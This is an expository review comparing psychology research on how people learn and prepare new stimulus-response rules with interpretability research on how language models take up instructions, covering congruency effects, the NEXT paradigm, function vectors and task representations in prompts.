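# What research on human learning from instructions implies for how language models take up and misapply instructions

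## Instructions in the laboratory and in language models

Instruction-based learning means acquiring a new behaviour from a description of it, without trial and error. People do it when they cook from an unfamiliar recipe or play a board game for the first time after hearing the rules. Experimental psychologists study it with very simple tasks. In one such task, a person reads two rules on a screen, "if N, press left" and "if P, press right", then presses the space bar to clear them. After some other work, a green N or a green P appears, and the person has two seconds to press the correct key. The next round uses two new symbols, and N and P never appear again.

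In 2012, Liefooghe, Wenke and De Houwer used this trial in *Instruction-based task-rule congruency effects* to test whether a rule that participants had not yet acted on would affect the other task. Each line on the screen is a stimulus-response rule because it ties an event, such as the letter N appearing, to an action, such as pressing the left key. To act on the rules, a person has to do more than remember two sentences. They have to attend to which symbol appears, ignore its font, keep a finger near each key, and have the pairing ready. Psychologists call this combination of settings a task set.

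Most theories of instruction-based learning hold that a person must convert a new rule from declarative form, a fact they can state, into procedural form, in which seeing the N triggers the key press. Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, describe this conversion as critical for success. Theeuwes (2015), in *Automatic effects of instructions and practice*, summarises a wider model of working memory that includes this distinction, in which one part holds facts and episodes and another holds the settings for the current task. Researchers infer the conversion, very often from a congruency effect, rather than observing it directly.

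A congruency effect occurs when people respond more slowly or less accurately because something irrelevant is associated with a different response from the required one. Suppose a person must press left for green and right for blue, and the coloured square can appear on either side of the screen. The square's position is irrelevant, but people respond faster or more accurately when a green square appears on the left than when it appears on the right. Irrelevant symbols beside a target can have the same effect, and so can the rule of another task. Measuring this effect is useful because it can reveal influences that the person did not intend and may be trying to resist.

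### Why each rule appears only once

*Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) illustrates how instructions speed up learning with a small grid of perceptions and actions, in which the learner has to find the one correct pairing. Blind trial and error may take 16 attempts. In the paper's example, the learner needs six attempts if a teacher rewards them for getting closer, and only one if they are told to "point left when you see a hollow diamond".

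That speed makes the ability hard to study. After one execution the task is no longer new, because the person can draw on a memory of having done it. Cole and colleagues cite a sharp shift in behaviour between the first and second encounters with a task, even when people did other tasks in between. Each new task therefore yields only one clean measurement per person, and a single reaction time is mostly noise.

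Researchers deal with this by inventing many tasks and pooling the first trials. Liefooghe and Verbruggen (2019), in *On the Assimilation of Instructions*, sorted 144 four-letter nouns at random into 48 sets of three for each participant and used each set in only one run. In one run "cart" might mean left and "bike" right, with the third noun assigned to no key. Cole and an earlier team instead recombined familiar parts, building each task from three of 12 rules. A person might have to press with the left index finger if two words gave the same answer to the question "Is it sweet?". Many of these studies include practised tasks for comparison. *Exploring the Link between Novel Task Proceduralization and Motor Simulation* explains that people can retrieve a practised task set from long-term memory but have to assemble a new one from scratch. The difference between the two therefore isolates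 the process of converting instructions into a task set.

Only the content of these tasks is new, though. In *Learning the Abstract General Task Structure in a Rapidly Changing Task Content*, Pereg, Harpaz and colleagues (2021) gave people short blocks, each with two new rules to follow for two trials. Responses still became faster over the experiment, because participants were learning the format that all the blocks shared. A "first attempt" in this literature is therefore a first attempt at new content by someone who has already practiced following the same kind of instructions.

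### How a language model receives an instruction

Language models also get practice at following instructions during training. In pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and learns to predict each token from those before it. The model can then already do some tasks if the prompt contains a few worked examples. But it does not reliably do what a user asks, because the most likely continuation of a question found on a web page may be another question. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, across many kinds of task.

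The gain extends beyond the tasks in the tuning set. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) contrasts systems trained on labelled examples of one task, which can handle new cases of that task, with systems trained on many instructions, which can also handle new tasks. Larger models tuned on more diverse tasks do significantly better on new ones. The form of the instruction also matters. GPT-2, an early model, performed poorly with the paragraph-long directions that researchers write for crowd workers, which contain definitions and lists of things to avoid. Later models followed such directions well after tuning on a variety of them.

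Both rounds of training change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A user's instruction enters as text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The model computes a pattern of internal activity for every token, and this activity feeds into the predictions for later tokens. A rule such as "if N, press left" affects the answer only through this activity.

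The effect can still be large. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the prompt redefines one word to mean another, for example "letter" to mean "mouse". The model then continues a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%. Some of the rise may not reflect uptake of the rule, because appearing in a prompt can by itself make a word more likely.

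Psychologists can observe a person's first attempt at following a new rule only once. Because a language model's weights are fixed, a researcher can repeat its first attempt a thousand times, provided that each prompt includes no text from earlier conversations. However, the researcher usually cannot establish that the task was absent from the training text. Arbitrary pairings of words and responses help with this problem, for much the same reason that they help in studies of people.

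### Measuring people and models

Psychologists mostly measure reaction time, along with errors. People follow simple instructed rules correctly on the great majority of trials, and much of the interference appears as a delay of tens of milliseconds in correct responses. Language models have no comparable delay, because the time a standard model takes to produce its next token depends on the hardware and the length of the text, and hardly at all on how difficult the choice is.

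Accuracy is an obvious but crude substitute. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 human tasks. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and ignore the colour the word spells. When the two conflicted, human accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models look far more distractible, but the text version replaces ink with a colour label and drops all timing, and people can protect their accuracy by slowing down. Some of the gap may also arise because 51 of the 54 models answered directly, with no room to work through a hard item first.

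For open-ended requests, researchers use the compliance rate, the share of a model's responses that satisfy a given instruction. A low rate is not in itself evidence of interference, because a model can fail to comply by refusing a forced choice or answering it with a paragraph, and neither shows that an old association biased it towards the wrong option. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates compliance with the response format first, then looks for interference only among the compliant answers. Models sort words under pairings that either fit or contradict common associations, such as those between gender and career. Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points more likely to give the task-consistent answer when the pairing fitted the association. For GPT-5 the difference was 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable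 from zero.

The most sensitive substitute is the log-probability margin:

margin = log p(correct answer) − log p(competing answer)

Suppose that without conflict a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.90 and its competitor 0.05, a margin of about 2.9 in natural logarithms. With conflict, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.35, and the margin falls to about 0.5. The correct word is more likely in both cases, so counting correct answers would miss the change. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses this margin with prompts that redefine a word for one passage, such as "doctor" to mean "forest", to track how strongly the familiar associate "hospital" still competes. An intervention on the model can make the familiar answer less likely without improving the margin if it also makes the correct answer less likely.

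Like reaction time, the margin varies among correct responses. The two measures have little else in common, and no formula converts a loss of margin into milliseconds.

Some human measures have no equivalent in language models. Before a hand movement, electrical activity over the motor cortex becomes stronger on the side that controls that hand, a signal called the lateralized readiness potential. *Powerful Instructions* (Meiran, Liefooghe and De Houwer) reviews experiments that used this signal to detect preparation of an instructed response. A text model has no hand movements to prepare, and its output probabilities describe the response itself rather than preparation for it. Elapsed time has no equivalent either. A person who waits a minute before acting on a rule may rehearse it, forget it or get distracted. Nothing happens in a model between one token and the next, so a delay can only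 consist of intervening text.

### An evolved counterpart of instruction tuning?

People and instruction-tuned models can both do new tasks from a description. In the position paper *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) proposes that evolution gave humans an instruction-following bias, a built-in readiness to treat language as guidance for action, and that this bias does for people what instruction tuning does for models. The paper reports no new experiment and relies on existing findings, most of them comparisons between species.

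Macaques often need many practice trials to learn simple associations between a stimulus and a response, while people can learn them at once. Kanzi, a bonobo, could carry out dozens of simple English requests, such as putting a ball on some pine needles. Cole and colleagues put his accuracy at 74%, about the same as a two-and-a-half-year-old child's. Kumar also cites overimitation, in which children who watched an adult perform a simple task copied the pointless steps along with the useful ones. Chimpanzees in the same set-up skipped the pointless steps. Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and dog puppies do better at such tasks than wolf pups of similar age, which suggests that selection can make animals responsive to human signals. The anterior prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that Kumar links to rules taken from instructions, is also disproportionately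 large in humans.

Some of these findings concern ability and others inclination. The macaques seem to lack an ability, whereas the chimpanzees solved their task but were not inclined to copy. Kumar's hypothesis concerns a bias, so the children and the dogs are the better evidence for it, although neither case involves a new task described in words. Kumar does mention later work in which verbal instructions strengthened overimitation. The difference between ability and inclination is easier to see in language models, because a pretrained model can often do a task and still fail to do it when asked. Cole and colleagues were more guarded about evolution. They thought it plausible that selection favoured the ability to learn from instructions, and added that selection on related abilities surely played a part.

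Kumar derives four groups of predictions. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex should represent a rule while the person is still reading it, and should predict later performance. Disrupting that region during instruction should impair new tasks but not well-learned ones. The bias should appear early in childhood, and be rudimentary or absent in other animals. Giving people and tuned models matched new tasks should show where their tendencies differ. Confirming the brain predictions would be weak evidence for the bias, since any theory in which the prefrontal cortex holds task rules makes the same predictions, with or without a special evolved bias. The developmental prediction could provide stronger evidence, although a skill that grows in step with language might simply be a product of language. Matched tasks are the most practical proposal, but they need a standard for what counts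 as a match.

### Three strengths of counterpart

An effect in a language model is a counterpart of a human effect if the two are similar in behaviour, in the conditions under which they appear, or in mechanism. Showing that the conditions are similar requires more evidence than showing that the behaviour is, and showing that the mechanism is similar requires the most.

Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence that people and models work in the same way. In the 2-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether the current one matches the letter two places earlier. A lure is a letter that matches one at the wrong distance. Hou and colleagues found that people and models both report a match more often for lures than for ordinary non-matching letters. But the models wrongly reported a match on 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people.

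An effect in a model is a counterpart in conditions if it grows, shrinks or vanishes when the human effect does. In three families of items in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, there was more interference with a redefined word when the model's ordinary preference for the familiar answer was stronger. Similarly, as Liefooghe and colleagues recount, when people switch between two tasks, the irrelevant task interferes more through stimuli they have often met in that task. Interference depends on the strength of the old association in both cases, but two quite different systems could share that dependence.

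People and language models share a mechanism for following instructions only if their internal steps correspond. Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019), in *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, found patterns of prefrontal activity specific to individual rules from the first time people carried them out. The closest candidates in language models are task vectors and function vectors, patterns of internal activity that make a model perform a task when researchers insert them elsewhere without the original prompt. Inserting a vector changes what the model does, but the brain patterns accompany the rule and might be by-products of using it. Evidence for a shared mechanism would have to show that the two states do the same job between reading a rule and acting on it, and that disturbing them produces the same failures.

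## How quickly a new instruction takes hold, and what it sets up

People usually follow a simple new rule correctly the first time they use it. Cole and colleagues cite two experiments in which participants gave the right response on about 90% of first trials. In one, people learned which hand to respond with for each of four unfamiliar shapes. In the other, they combined three rules into a task they had never done. Macaques took 20 trials to reach 90% when they learned which way to look for each of two pictures. The comparison is a little unfair because the macaques had to discover each pairing from feedback, without instructions. But they had also needed months of training in the task's general format, which the human participants picked up in seconds or minutes.

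A very short rule becomes usable in a fraction of a second. In *The speed of learning instructed stimulus-response association rules in human* (2013), participants saw a rule for 200 milliseconds and had to apply it after a delay of 50 to 1,300 milliseconds. They made few errors even at the shortest delay, which suggests that they had encoded the rule within about 250 milliseconds. But their responses were slow and variable at short delays. They were faster at longer delays, and matched ordinary reaction times by about 900 milliseconds after the rule had appeared. The 250-millisecond figure may be somewhat too low, because responding slowly gave participants more time to finish encoding.

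### The first execution and the second

People apply a new instruction less well the first time than the second, even when they have had plenty of time to prepare. Pereg and Meiran (2019), in *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)*, found this with blocks much like the trial with N and P. Participants studied new rules for at least three seconds and as long as they liked. They then saw the same symbols in red, and only had to press a fixed key to move on. When the symbols turned green, participants applied the rules for two trials, and then a new block began. They were slower and less accurate on the first green trial than on the second.

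Part of this slowdown could come from switching from the red task to the green one. But when Pereg and Meiran gave participants four new rules instead of two, average response time rose from 474 to 738 milliseconds, and the gap in speed between the first and second trials widened. In a second experiment, the gap did not widen for participants who had two new rules plus two familiar ones, in which an arrow pointed towards the hand they had to use. Everyone had to switch from red to green, so the extra slowdown must come from something else, most plausibly from holding more new pairings in mind.

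Time to prepare matters more for new tasks than for practised ones. *A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning* (2018) reports that people's disadvantage on new tasks was greatest when they had limited time to prepare. When they could set their own pace, they spent longer preparing for new tasks, and longer preparation was associated with better performance only on those tasks. This last result is a correlation, but it fits the idea that preparing for a new task involves some work that a practised task no longer requires.

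In the experiments by Ruge and colleagues, people kept improving after the second trial, becoming faster and more accurate over the first four uses of a set of rules. The improvement was steeper when they had read ten rules beforehand than when they had read four.

Instructions often leave part of a task unstated. For example, if people read that N goes with the left of two keys and that the other letter is P, they have to infer that P goes with the right key. In such experiments, people mostly responded less efficiently to the rule they had inferred than to the rule they had read, but only on the first trial after the instructions. If the inferred letter first appeared on the second trial, they handled it as well as the other letter. Responding to either letter seems to prepare the whole task, including the rule that the person has not yet used. The disadvantage for the inferred rule was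 small. In one experiment it averaged 47 milliseconds over the first third of the blocks and 12 milliseconds over the last third, though in two others it did not reliably shrink.

This gives the first execution a role in human learning that it cannot have in a standard language model. A model's second attempt differs from its first only if the first answer is still in the prompt, where it serves as a worked example. The model may then do better, and the improvement would look like the human one. But the model computes the same activity for the same text whether it or a researcher wrote the answer, so carrying out a rule can help it no more than reading the same example would. Models also seem to gain less from repetition. Hou and colleagues found that models recall most of a word list right away and do not improve over trials.

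First-attempt performance thus shows only that people and language models behave similarly. To find out whether they also process instructions similarly, researchers have to look at what happens between reading a rule and acting on it.

### Three phases of following an instruction

*Following new task instructions* (Brass, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2017) divides the process of following a new instruction into three phases. In the instruction phase, a person turns the words into a task model, an organised representation of which conditions call for which actions. In the implementation phase, parts of the task model become highly accessible and can guide behaviour. In the application phase, the person applies the rule that fits the situation.

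In the trial with N and P, the person reads the screen and forms a task model with two rules. While waiting for a green letter, they get both rules ready because they don't know which letter will come. The N then triggers the left key press. The names of the phases can be confusing, because many psychologists, including Cole and colleagues, use "implementation" to mean carrying out the task, while Brass and colleagues use it to mean getting ready to carry it out.

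Reaction times alone cannot distinguish the two phases in this account from a single process that strengthens gradually. In the 2013 experiment, participants could respond accurately well before they could respond quickly. They may have formed the task model first and brought it into readiness afterwards, but a single gradual process would produce the same pattern. The paper proposes such a process, in which connections between neurons grow stronger during the delay, so the neurons that start the response reach their firing threshold sooner.

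*Bindings for Action* (Frischkorn, Courage and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more detailed theory of what a rule in readiness might consist of. In this model, working memory has two modules for action. One holds the task sets that a person has learned and selects the one that fits the situation. The other has limited capacity and holds the connections between stimuli and responses for the current task. Once these connections are in place, a stimulus activates the responses connected to it, and the person makes the most strongly activated one. Psychologists call this a "prepared reflex" because it is fast and automatic. When a person loads a new task set, some of the old connections remain and interfere with it.

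A person given a new task has no stored set to select. Pereg and Meiran explain that the person can draw on long-term memory for the letters and key presses, which are familiar, but has to hold the link between N and "left" in the limited module. Long-term memory has no record of that link, at least until the person first carries out the instruction.

A person can follow a new instruction even without being able to form such records. Cole and colleagues mention the patient H.M., who could not store new facts after surgery removed much of his hippocampus. He could still follow the rules of a task in which he traced a shape while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Similarly, a language model can follow a rule in its prompt without any change to its weights. The likeness is limited, because in the working-memory model an instruction does temporarily change connections.

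### What changes in the brain before a person acts

If preparation turns a rule from declarative into procedural form, brain activity should differ between people about to carry out an instruction and people who only have to remember it. Researchers test this by decoding, which means recording activity across many small volumes of the brain and checking whether they can tell from the pattern which instruction the person has read.

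*Initial learning in the brain* (Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge, 2024) describes an earlier study that made this comparison. While people were reading the instructions, researchers could decode them from frontal and parietal regions in both conditions. During the delay that followed, researchers could decode them only if the person was going to carry them out. Better decoding from visual regions during the delay was also associated with faster responses afterwards. One possible reason is that frontal and parietal regions tune the visual system in advance to the symbols that matter.

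These results show that people do something more with a rule when they intend to use it, and that this intention also affects their behaviour in other tasks. They do not show whether the intention changes the form of the rule or only strengthens it. Sobrado, Palenciano and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of task demands on the neural patterns*, found evidence that it strengthens the rule. Their participants read instructions such as to press A if a grid of pictures contained two women and one happy person, and L otherwise. In some blocks they then saw the grid and responded. In others they saw a second sentence and judged whether it was the same as the first. The researchers used brain activity to decode features of the instruction, such as whether it required one key press or a sequence of two. They could decode these features more clearly from frontal and parietal regions when people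 were preparing to act. But preparing to act and preparing to compare sentences involved overlapping regions, and the brain represented the features in a code common to both.

González-García, Formica and colleagues (2020), in *Frontoparietal action-oriented codes support novel instruction implementation*, found evidence that people hold new instructions in two forms: as rules they are ready to use and as rules they are only remembering. To identify the brain activity for each form, the researchers gave people two extra tasks after the main experiment. In one, people read pairings such as "elephant, left index finger" and then responded to a picture with the correct finger. In the other, they read similar pairings but only judged whether a picture and a finger name belonged together. The researchers used brain activity from the first task as a template for the ready-to-use form, and activity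 from the second as a template for the remembered form.

In the main experiment, people read four new pairings, and an arrow then usually showed which two they might need. A picture appeared, on average, a little over two seconds after the arrow disappeared. During that gap, activity in frontal and parietal regions matched both templates, each independently of the other. How strongly it matched the action template predicted how well people performed.

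The two studies disagree less than they seem to. González-García and colleagues statistically removed whatever the two templates had in common, so their method was designed to find what is specific to each form. Sobrado and colleagues looked for what the forms share, by testing for a code that carried over from one condition to the other. They also decoded general features of an instruction, not particular pairings. The results can both be true if people keep a stable description of the task while adding something that prepares them to act. In that case, "recoding" is a fair term only if it does not imply that the original form disappears.

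People may also rehearse the movement itself when they take in an instruction. Fregni and colleagues showed 80 participants pictures with the correct button marked below each one and told them to remember the pairings without pressing anything. The researchers could still decode the rules from activity in the primary motor and sensory cortices. Each picture in a block went with a different finger, so the activity may reflect the finger and not the whole rule. Even so, the result suggests that people covertly rehearse a response while they are still learning it. It does not show that they do so at first reading, because the analysis left out the first presentation of each picture.

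When a task has several rules, people also have to combine them. Cole and colleagues describe brain recordings from the task about sweetness and index fingers. As people prepared for a new combination of rules, activity spread from the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex towards the front. For practised combinations, it spread in the opposite direction. They interpret this to mean that people build a new task from its separate rules, but recall a practised task as a whole and use it to activate its rules.

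### Extracting a task from a language model

Researchers can examine preparation in a language model more directly, because they can read and overwrite any part of its internal activity. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a series of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the activity for the current one. Researchers extract a function vector on the assumption that a small number of these heads bring together the information about which task to do.

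Todd and colleagues developed the method in 2024 for prompts made up of worked examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues adapted it to instructions. Take the task of naming a country's capital. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers collect prompts that the model answers correctly, each with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" and a question such as "Egypt". They record the output of every attention head at the last token before the answer, and average each head's output over 100 prompts.
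2. They replace the instruction with text that is about as long and as predictable but does not describe the task, such as a passage from Wikipedia. The model now has little reason to answer "Cairo".
3. They run the model on this uninformative prompt and overwrite the output of a single head with its average from the first step. They do this for each head in turn, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.
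4. They select the 20 heads with the largest effects across all the tasks. For any one task, the sum of these heads' averages is the function vector.
5. They give the model a bare question with no instruction, and add the function vector to its activity about a third of the way through the layers.

The measurement in the third step is the head's causal effect:

effect of a head = p(correct answer | uninformative prompt, head set to its task average) − p(correct answer | uninformative prompt)

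For example, if overwriting one head raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.02 to 0.05, that head has an effect of 0.03. For answers longer than one token, the formula uses the first token's probability.

The method worked for instructions. Across about 50 simple tasks, adding the vector raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This surprised Davidson and colleagues, because people can word an instruction in many ways, and different wordings might not have had similar effects on the same few heads. However, they selected favourable wordings, keeping the five that worked best for each task from candidates written by another language model.

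### Instructions and examples set up a task differently

People and language models can both learn the capital-city task from a description or from a few examples. To test whether the two routes lead to the same internal state, Davidson and colleagues repeated the procedure with prompts that contained ten examples and compared the heads it selected with those it had selected for instructions. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, only 4 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples. In the two models with 3 billion, 7 were.

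These overlaps are small but larger than expected by chance. The larger models have 1,024 heads each, so two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average. Instructions and examples therefore seem to work through partly overlapping mechanisms.

The top heads for instructions had smaller individual effects than the top heads for examples, so information from an instruction seems to be spread over more of the model. Mixed vectors, which combined the heads from one kind of prompt with the average activity from the other, worked less well than ordinary vectors. Of the two mixtures, instruction heads with example activity usually worked better than example heads with instruction activity. Adding the instruction and example vectors together generally improved accuracy more than adding either alone. The two may carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector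 twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from making a larger change to the model's activity.

Instruction tuning matters much more for learning tasks from instructions than for learning them from examples. Models could learn from examples before any tuning, and tuning did not change how many attention heads the two routes shared. But instruction vectors were substantially more effective in tuned models. In the OLMo-2 family, which has published versions from successive stages of training, instruction vectors improved after tuning on suitable responses and again after training on preferences between responses, then hardly changed in a final stage of reinforcement learning. In several cases, a vector from a tuned model could also make its untuned version do the task almost as accurately as the tuned model. The untuned models could evidently do these tasks already, so tuning seems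 to have improved the step from an instruction to the internal state that starts the task.

That finding also limits the comparison with people. A model has seen many examples of naming capitals and finding antonyms in its training text, so an instruction vector for such a task may point to an ability that the model already has. In the working-memory model that Frischkorn and colleagues review, this resembles selecting a stored task set. A new rule such as "if N, press left" requires the other module, in which a person forms a new link. The human experiments use arbitrary pairings to study how people form such links, while the experiments on function vectors have mostly studied something closer to selection.

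Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation of a task, but they caution that a different method might reveal one. Their models were also small by current standards, and the tasks needed only short answers.

### When the task appears in the prompt

A function vector contains the activity of certain attention heads at the last token before the answer, so it cannot show when the model began to set up the task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined earlier tokens, using prompts with up to 32 worked examples. Each example was a question labelled "Q:" and an answer labelled "A:". The main experiments used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, and the main findings also held for three Qwen3 models.

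The researchers made two measurements at each token that recurs in every example, such as "Q", "A" and the colons. First, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activity at that token which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. Second, they copied that activity into the same place in a prompt with a new question and no examples, and checked whether the model now did the task. They call a representation that passes the second test transferable.

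Once the model had read one full example, the classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. It still did well when the tasks shared their vocabulary, so cues such as the country names in a prompt about capitals explain at most some of its success. The transferable form, however, appeared almost only at the colon after "A", the last token before an answer. At the other tokens, copying the activity had almost no effect in most tasks. The transferable form appeared before each answer, faded while the model read the next question, and returned before the next answer. It also improved with the number of examples, so the model was not starting afresh each time.

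For some tasks, the model never formed a representation that transferred well. When it had to count how many of three words were colours or fruits, activity from the colon recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples produced. Other prompts combined several tasks, for instance an antonym followed by a capital. In these, activity at the colon supported only the first task, and representations of the later ones formed at the commas just before their answers. In the human experiments with inferred rules, people seem to get the whole task ready on the first trial. This difference may come from the tasks, since the people were waiting for one of two possible letters, while the models had a fixed sequence to work through. A person reciting a sequence might also leave the later steps until they came up.

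These two representations may work like the two forms of a rule in people, though for now this is a hypothesis. The identity of the task would correspond to the declarative form, which a person holds throughout, and the transferable representation to the procedural form, which makes the person ready to act. Each pair consists of information about a task and a state that can bring about its performance, and in each pair the two partly overlap. However, a classifier's success shows only that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it or could put the rule into words, which is what declarative form means in people.

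The experiment is also limited because it used examples and no instructions. It shows that a language model can carry information about a task through a whole prompt while holding the transferable form only briefly. The same might be true of instructions, since the model has to produce its answer at a particular token in either case. But the timing could differ, because the model can prepare for an answer many times in a prompt with many examples and may do so only once in a prompt with an instruction. The two kinds of prompt also share few attention heads, which is another reason the timing could differ.

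### Preparing in advance or when an answer is due

The evidence on people and on models does not support a sharp division between the two. Together, though, these findings suggest that people get a rule ready before the symbol appears, while models may assemble the task only when they have to answer.

People start preparing before they carry out an instruction, but they don't finish. González-García and colleagues found the action-ready form before the picture appeared, when people did not yet know which response they would make. If preparation were complete by then, people would not be slower on the first execution. Cole and colleagues add that people cannot fully prepare for some instructions in advance. For example, a person who has to judge whether two words are both sweet cannot prepare to move a particular finger until they have seen the words. Preparation then probably continues while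 they first carry out the task.

Models do some of the preparation before the last colon. The activity at that colon depends on what the model has computed at earlier tokens, because attention heads can only gather information that is already there. Li and colleagues also found that they could partly set up the task by copying activity from the colon after "Q", where the model had not yet read the question, to the colon before the answer. Their main method moves the activity of one token in one layer, so it could miss preparation spread over several tokens, as they acknowledge.

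People also prepare differently when they do not have to remember the instructions, which is a further reason for caution. In the second experiment by Ruge and colleagues, one condition marked the correct response on the screen beside every word, so participants never needed to memorise the rules. They responded faster and more accurately than participants working from memory, but activity in the prefrontal cortex specific to individual rules appeared mainly in the memory condition. A language model is always closer to the marked condition, because its instruction stays in the prompt, available at every later token. It may therefore be fairer to compare a model that sets up a task at the last moment with a person who still has the instruction sheet in front of them.

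Preparing early has a drawback for people as well as a benefit. *The task novelty paradox* argues that the flexibility that lets people take up a new task at once also activates the task's actions in situations where they don't belong. A system that waited until an answer was due might avoid some of this interference, but it would then have to find the right rule quickly.

To test this directly, researchers could instruct a model to follow arbitrary pairings, such as answering "left" to N and "right" to P, then add some neutral text and present one of the letters. They could copy the model's activity from each point in this prompt into one without the rules. If the model prepares as people do, activity from before the letter should be enough to make it follow both rules. If it assembles the task at the end, only activity from just before the answer should work. The researchers would have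 to limit how much they copied, because copying the activity of every token in the instruction would effectively give the model the instruction again. They would therefore measure how early a small part of the activity is enough to make the model follow the rules.

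## Instructions that act before they are needed

When people prepare a new rule before they need it, the rule can affect what they do in the meantime. Psychologists call this an automatic effect of instructions, meaning that a rule someone has received but never carried out influences their behaviour without their intending it. Most researchers had assumed that automatic behaviour was either inborn, like looking towards something that suddenly appears, or a result of long practice, like reading a word. Meiran and colleagues point out that this effect conflicts with that assumption, because a rule someone read ten seconds ago is neither inborn nor practised.

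### Two tasks with the same letters

Early experiments gave only indirect evidence. In some, people read that they would later press left for P and right for L. Before using these rules, they judged which of two letters was bigger by pressing a central key once or twice. They were slower when the letters' positions on the screen conflicted with the instructed sides. But pressing a central key involves neither left nor right, so Liefooghe and colleagues thought these results could not show directly that a letter activates its instructed response. Their own design uses the same letters and the same two keys for both tasks.

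The rules about N and P make up the inducer task, which people have just been taught but have not yet performed. Before the green letter appears, they perform a diagnostic task, which researchers use to measure the influence of those rules. An N or a P appears in black, upright or in italics. The person has to ignore which letter it is and respond to the font, for example by pressing left for upright and right for italic. This repeats 4, 8 or 16 times. People cannot predict when the series will end, so they have a reason to keep the letter rules ready.

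An upright N is congruent because the font and the waiting rule both point to the left key. An italic N is incongruent because the font requires the right key while the waiting rule points to the left. For P, the italic letter is congruent and the upright one is incongruent. Each letter and each font therefore occurs in both kinds of trial, so neither the letter nor the font alone can explain a difference between congruent and incongruent trials.

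In the first experiment, 52 students averaged 726 milliseconds on congruent trials and 750 on incongruent ones, with error rates of 4% and 7%. Liefooghe and colleagues analysed only runs in which the person later applied the letter rule correctly, so the effect came from rules that people had understood and retained.

The experiment also tested what a waiting rule contains. One group used the same keys for both tasks. A second used the middle fingers for one task and the index fingers for the other. A third pressed keys for the green letter but answered the font question aloud, saying "left" or "right" in Dutch. All three groups were slower on incongruent trials (first three rows of the table). The rule can evidently link N to the idea of "left" without specifying a finger or even a hand movement. The evidence is weaker for the group that spoke, because they made no more errors on incongruent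 trials than on congruent ones.

| Group | Congruent (ms) | Incongruent (ms) | Difference (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: same keys for both tasks | 697 | 715 | 18 |
| Experiment 1: different fingers | 707 | 739 | 32 |
| Experiment 1: font task answered aloud | 774 | 794 | 20 |
| Experiment 2: rules to be carried out | 737 | 760 | 23 |
| Experiment 2: rules to be recognised on screen | 681 | 670 | −11 |
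| Experiment 2: rules to be recognised by ear | 654 | 640 | −14 |
| Experiment 2: rules to be recalled aloud | 692 | 691 | −1 |

The second experiment tested whether holding the rules in memory is enough. If people silently repeat "N, left", having to press right for an N might feel wrong even if the letter activates no response. Liefooghe and colleagues therefore divided 72 new participants into four groups. One group had to carry out the rules, as before. Two others had to judge at the end of the run whether a pair of rules matched the ones they had read. One of these groups saw the pair on the screen, and the other heard it from the experimenter. The last group had to say the rules aloud from memory.

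Only the people who had to carry out the rules showed the effect. Poor learning probably doesn't explain why the recall group didn't show it, because that group studied the rules for about eight seconds, twice as long as the group that had to act on them. The group that had to act was also slower overall, which can inflate differences between conditions, but the result held after a logarithmic transformation to reduce this problem. Liefooghe and colleagues concluded that people form a task set only when they expect to apply the rules, and that the task set causes the interference.

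### Interference on the first trial after the instruction

Practice could also explain these results, because it can make a response automatic. People might occasionally apply the letter rule to a black letter by mistake, and each slip would give them a little practice. *How Does the (Re)Presentation of Instructions Influence Their Implementation?* (Longman, Liefooghe and Verbruggen, 2019) describes this objection and the design that answers it. Meiran and another team introduced that design, called NEXT, in 2015. It is the one with red and green symbols that Pereg and Meiran later used to compare first and second executions of a rule.

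People move past the red symbols by pressing a fixed key, which is also one of the two response keys. Suppose the rules are to press left for X and right for Y, and the fixed key is the right key. A red Y is then compatible with the fixed key, but a red X is not. People press the fixed key more slowly when they see the X, although the letter is irrelevant and they have no choice to make.

Meiran and colleagues report that this effect was largest on the first red trial in every experiment up to their review. On that trial, people have not yet had a chance to apply the rule by mistake, so such mistakes cannot have caused the effect. Most of the effect comes from slower responses on incompatible trials. People responded more slowly to the letters on those trials than to neutral letters that no rule mentioned, which suggests that the letter brings up a competing response.

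The effect lasted longer when people had to be more ready to apply the rules. When only two green trials followed the red phase, people had little chance to show that they could apply the rules, and the effect persisted throughout that phase. With ten green trials, they could prepare less and learn by doing, and the effect faded quickly.

Recordings of the lateralized readiness potential give more direct evidence that the waiting rule affects the motor system. Meiran and colleagues describe an experiment with the inducer-diagnostic design in which this signal shifted towards the hand that the waiting rule specified. On slow incongruent trials, the signal briefly favoured the wrong hand about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, then shifted towards the correct one. People were thus starting to prepare a response that they then suppressed.

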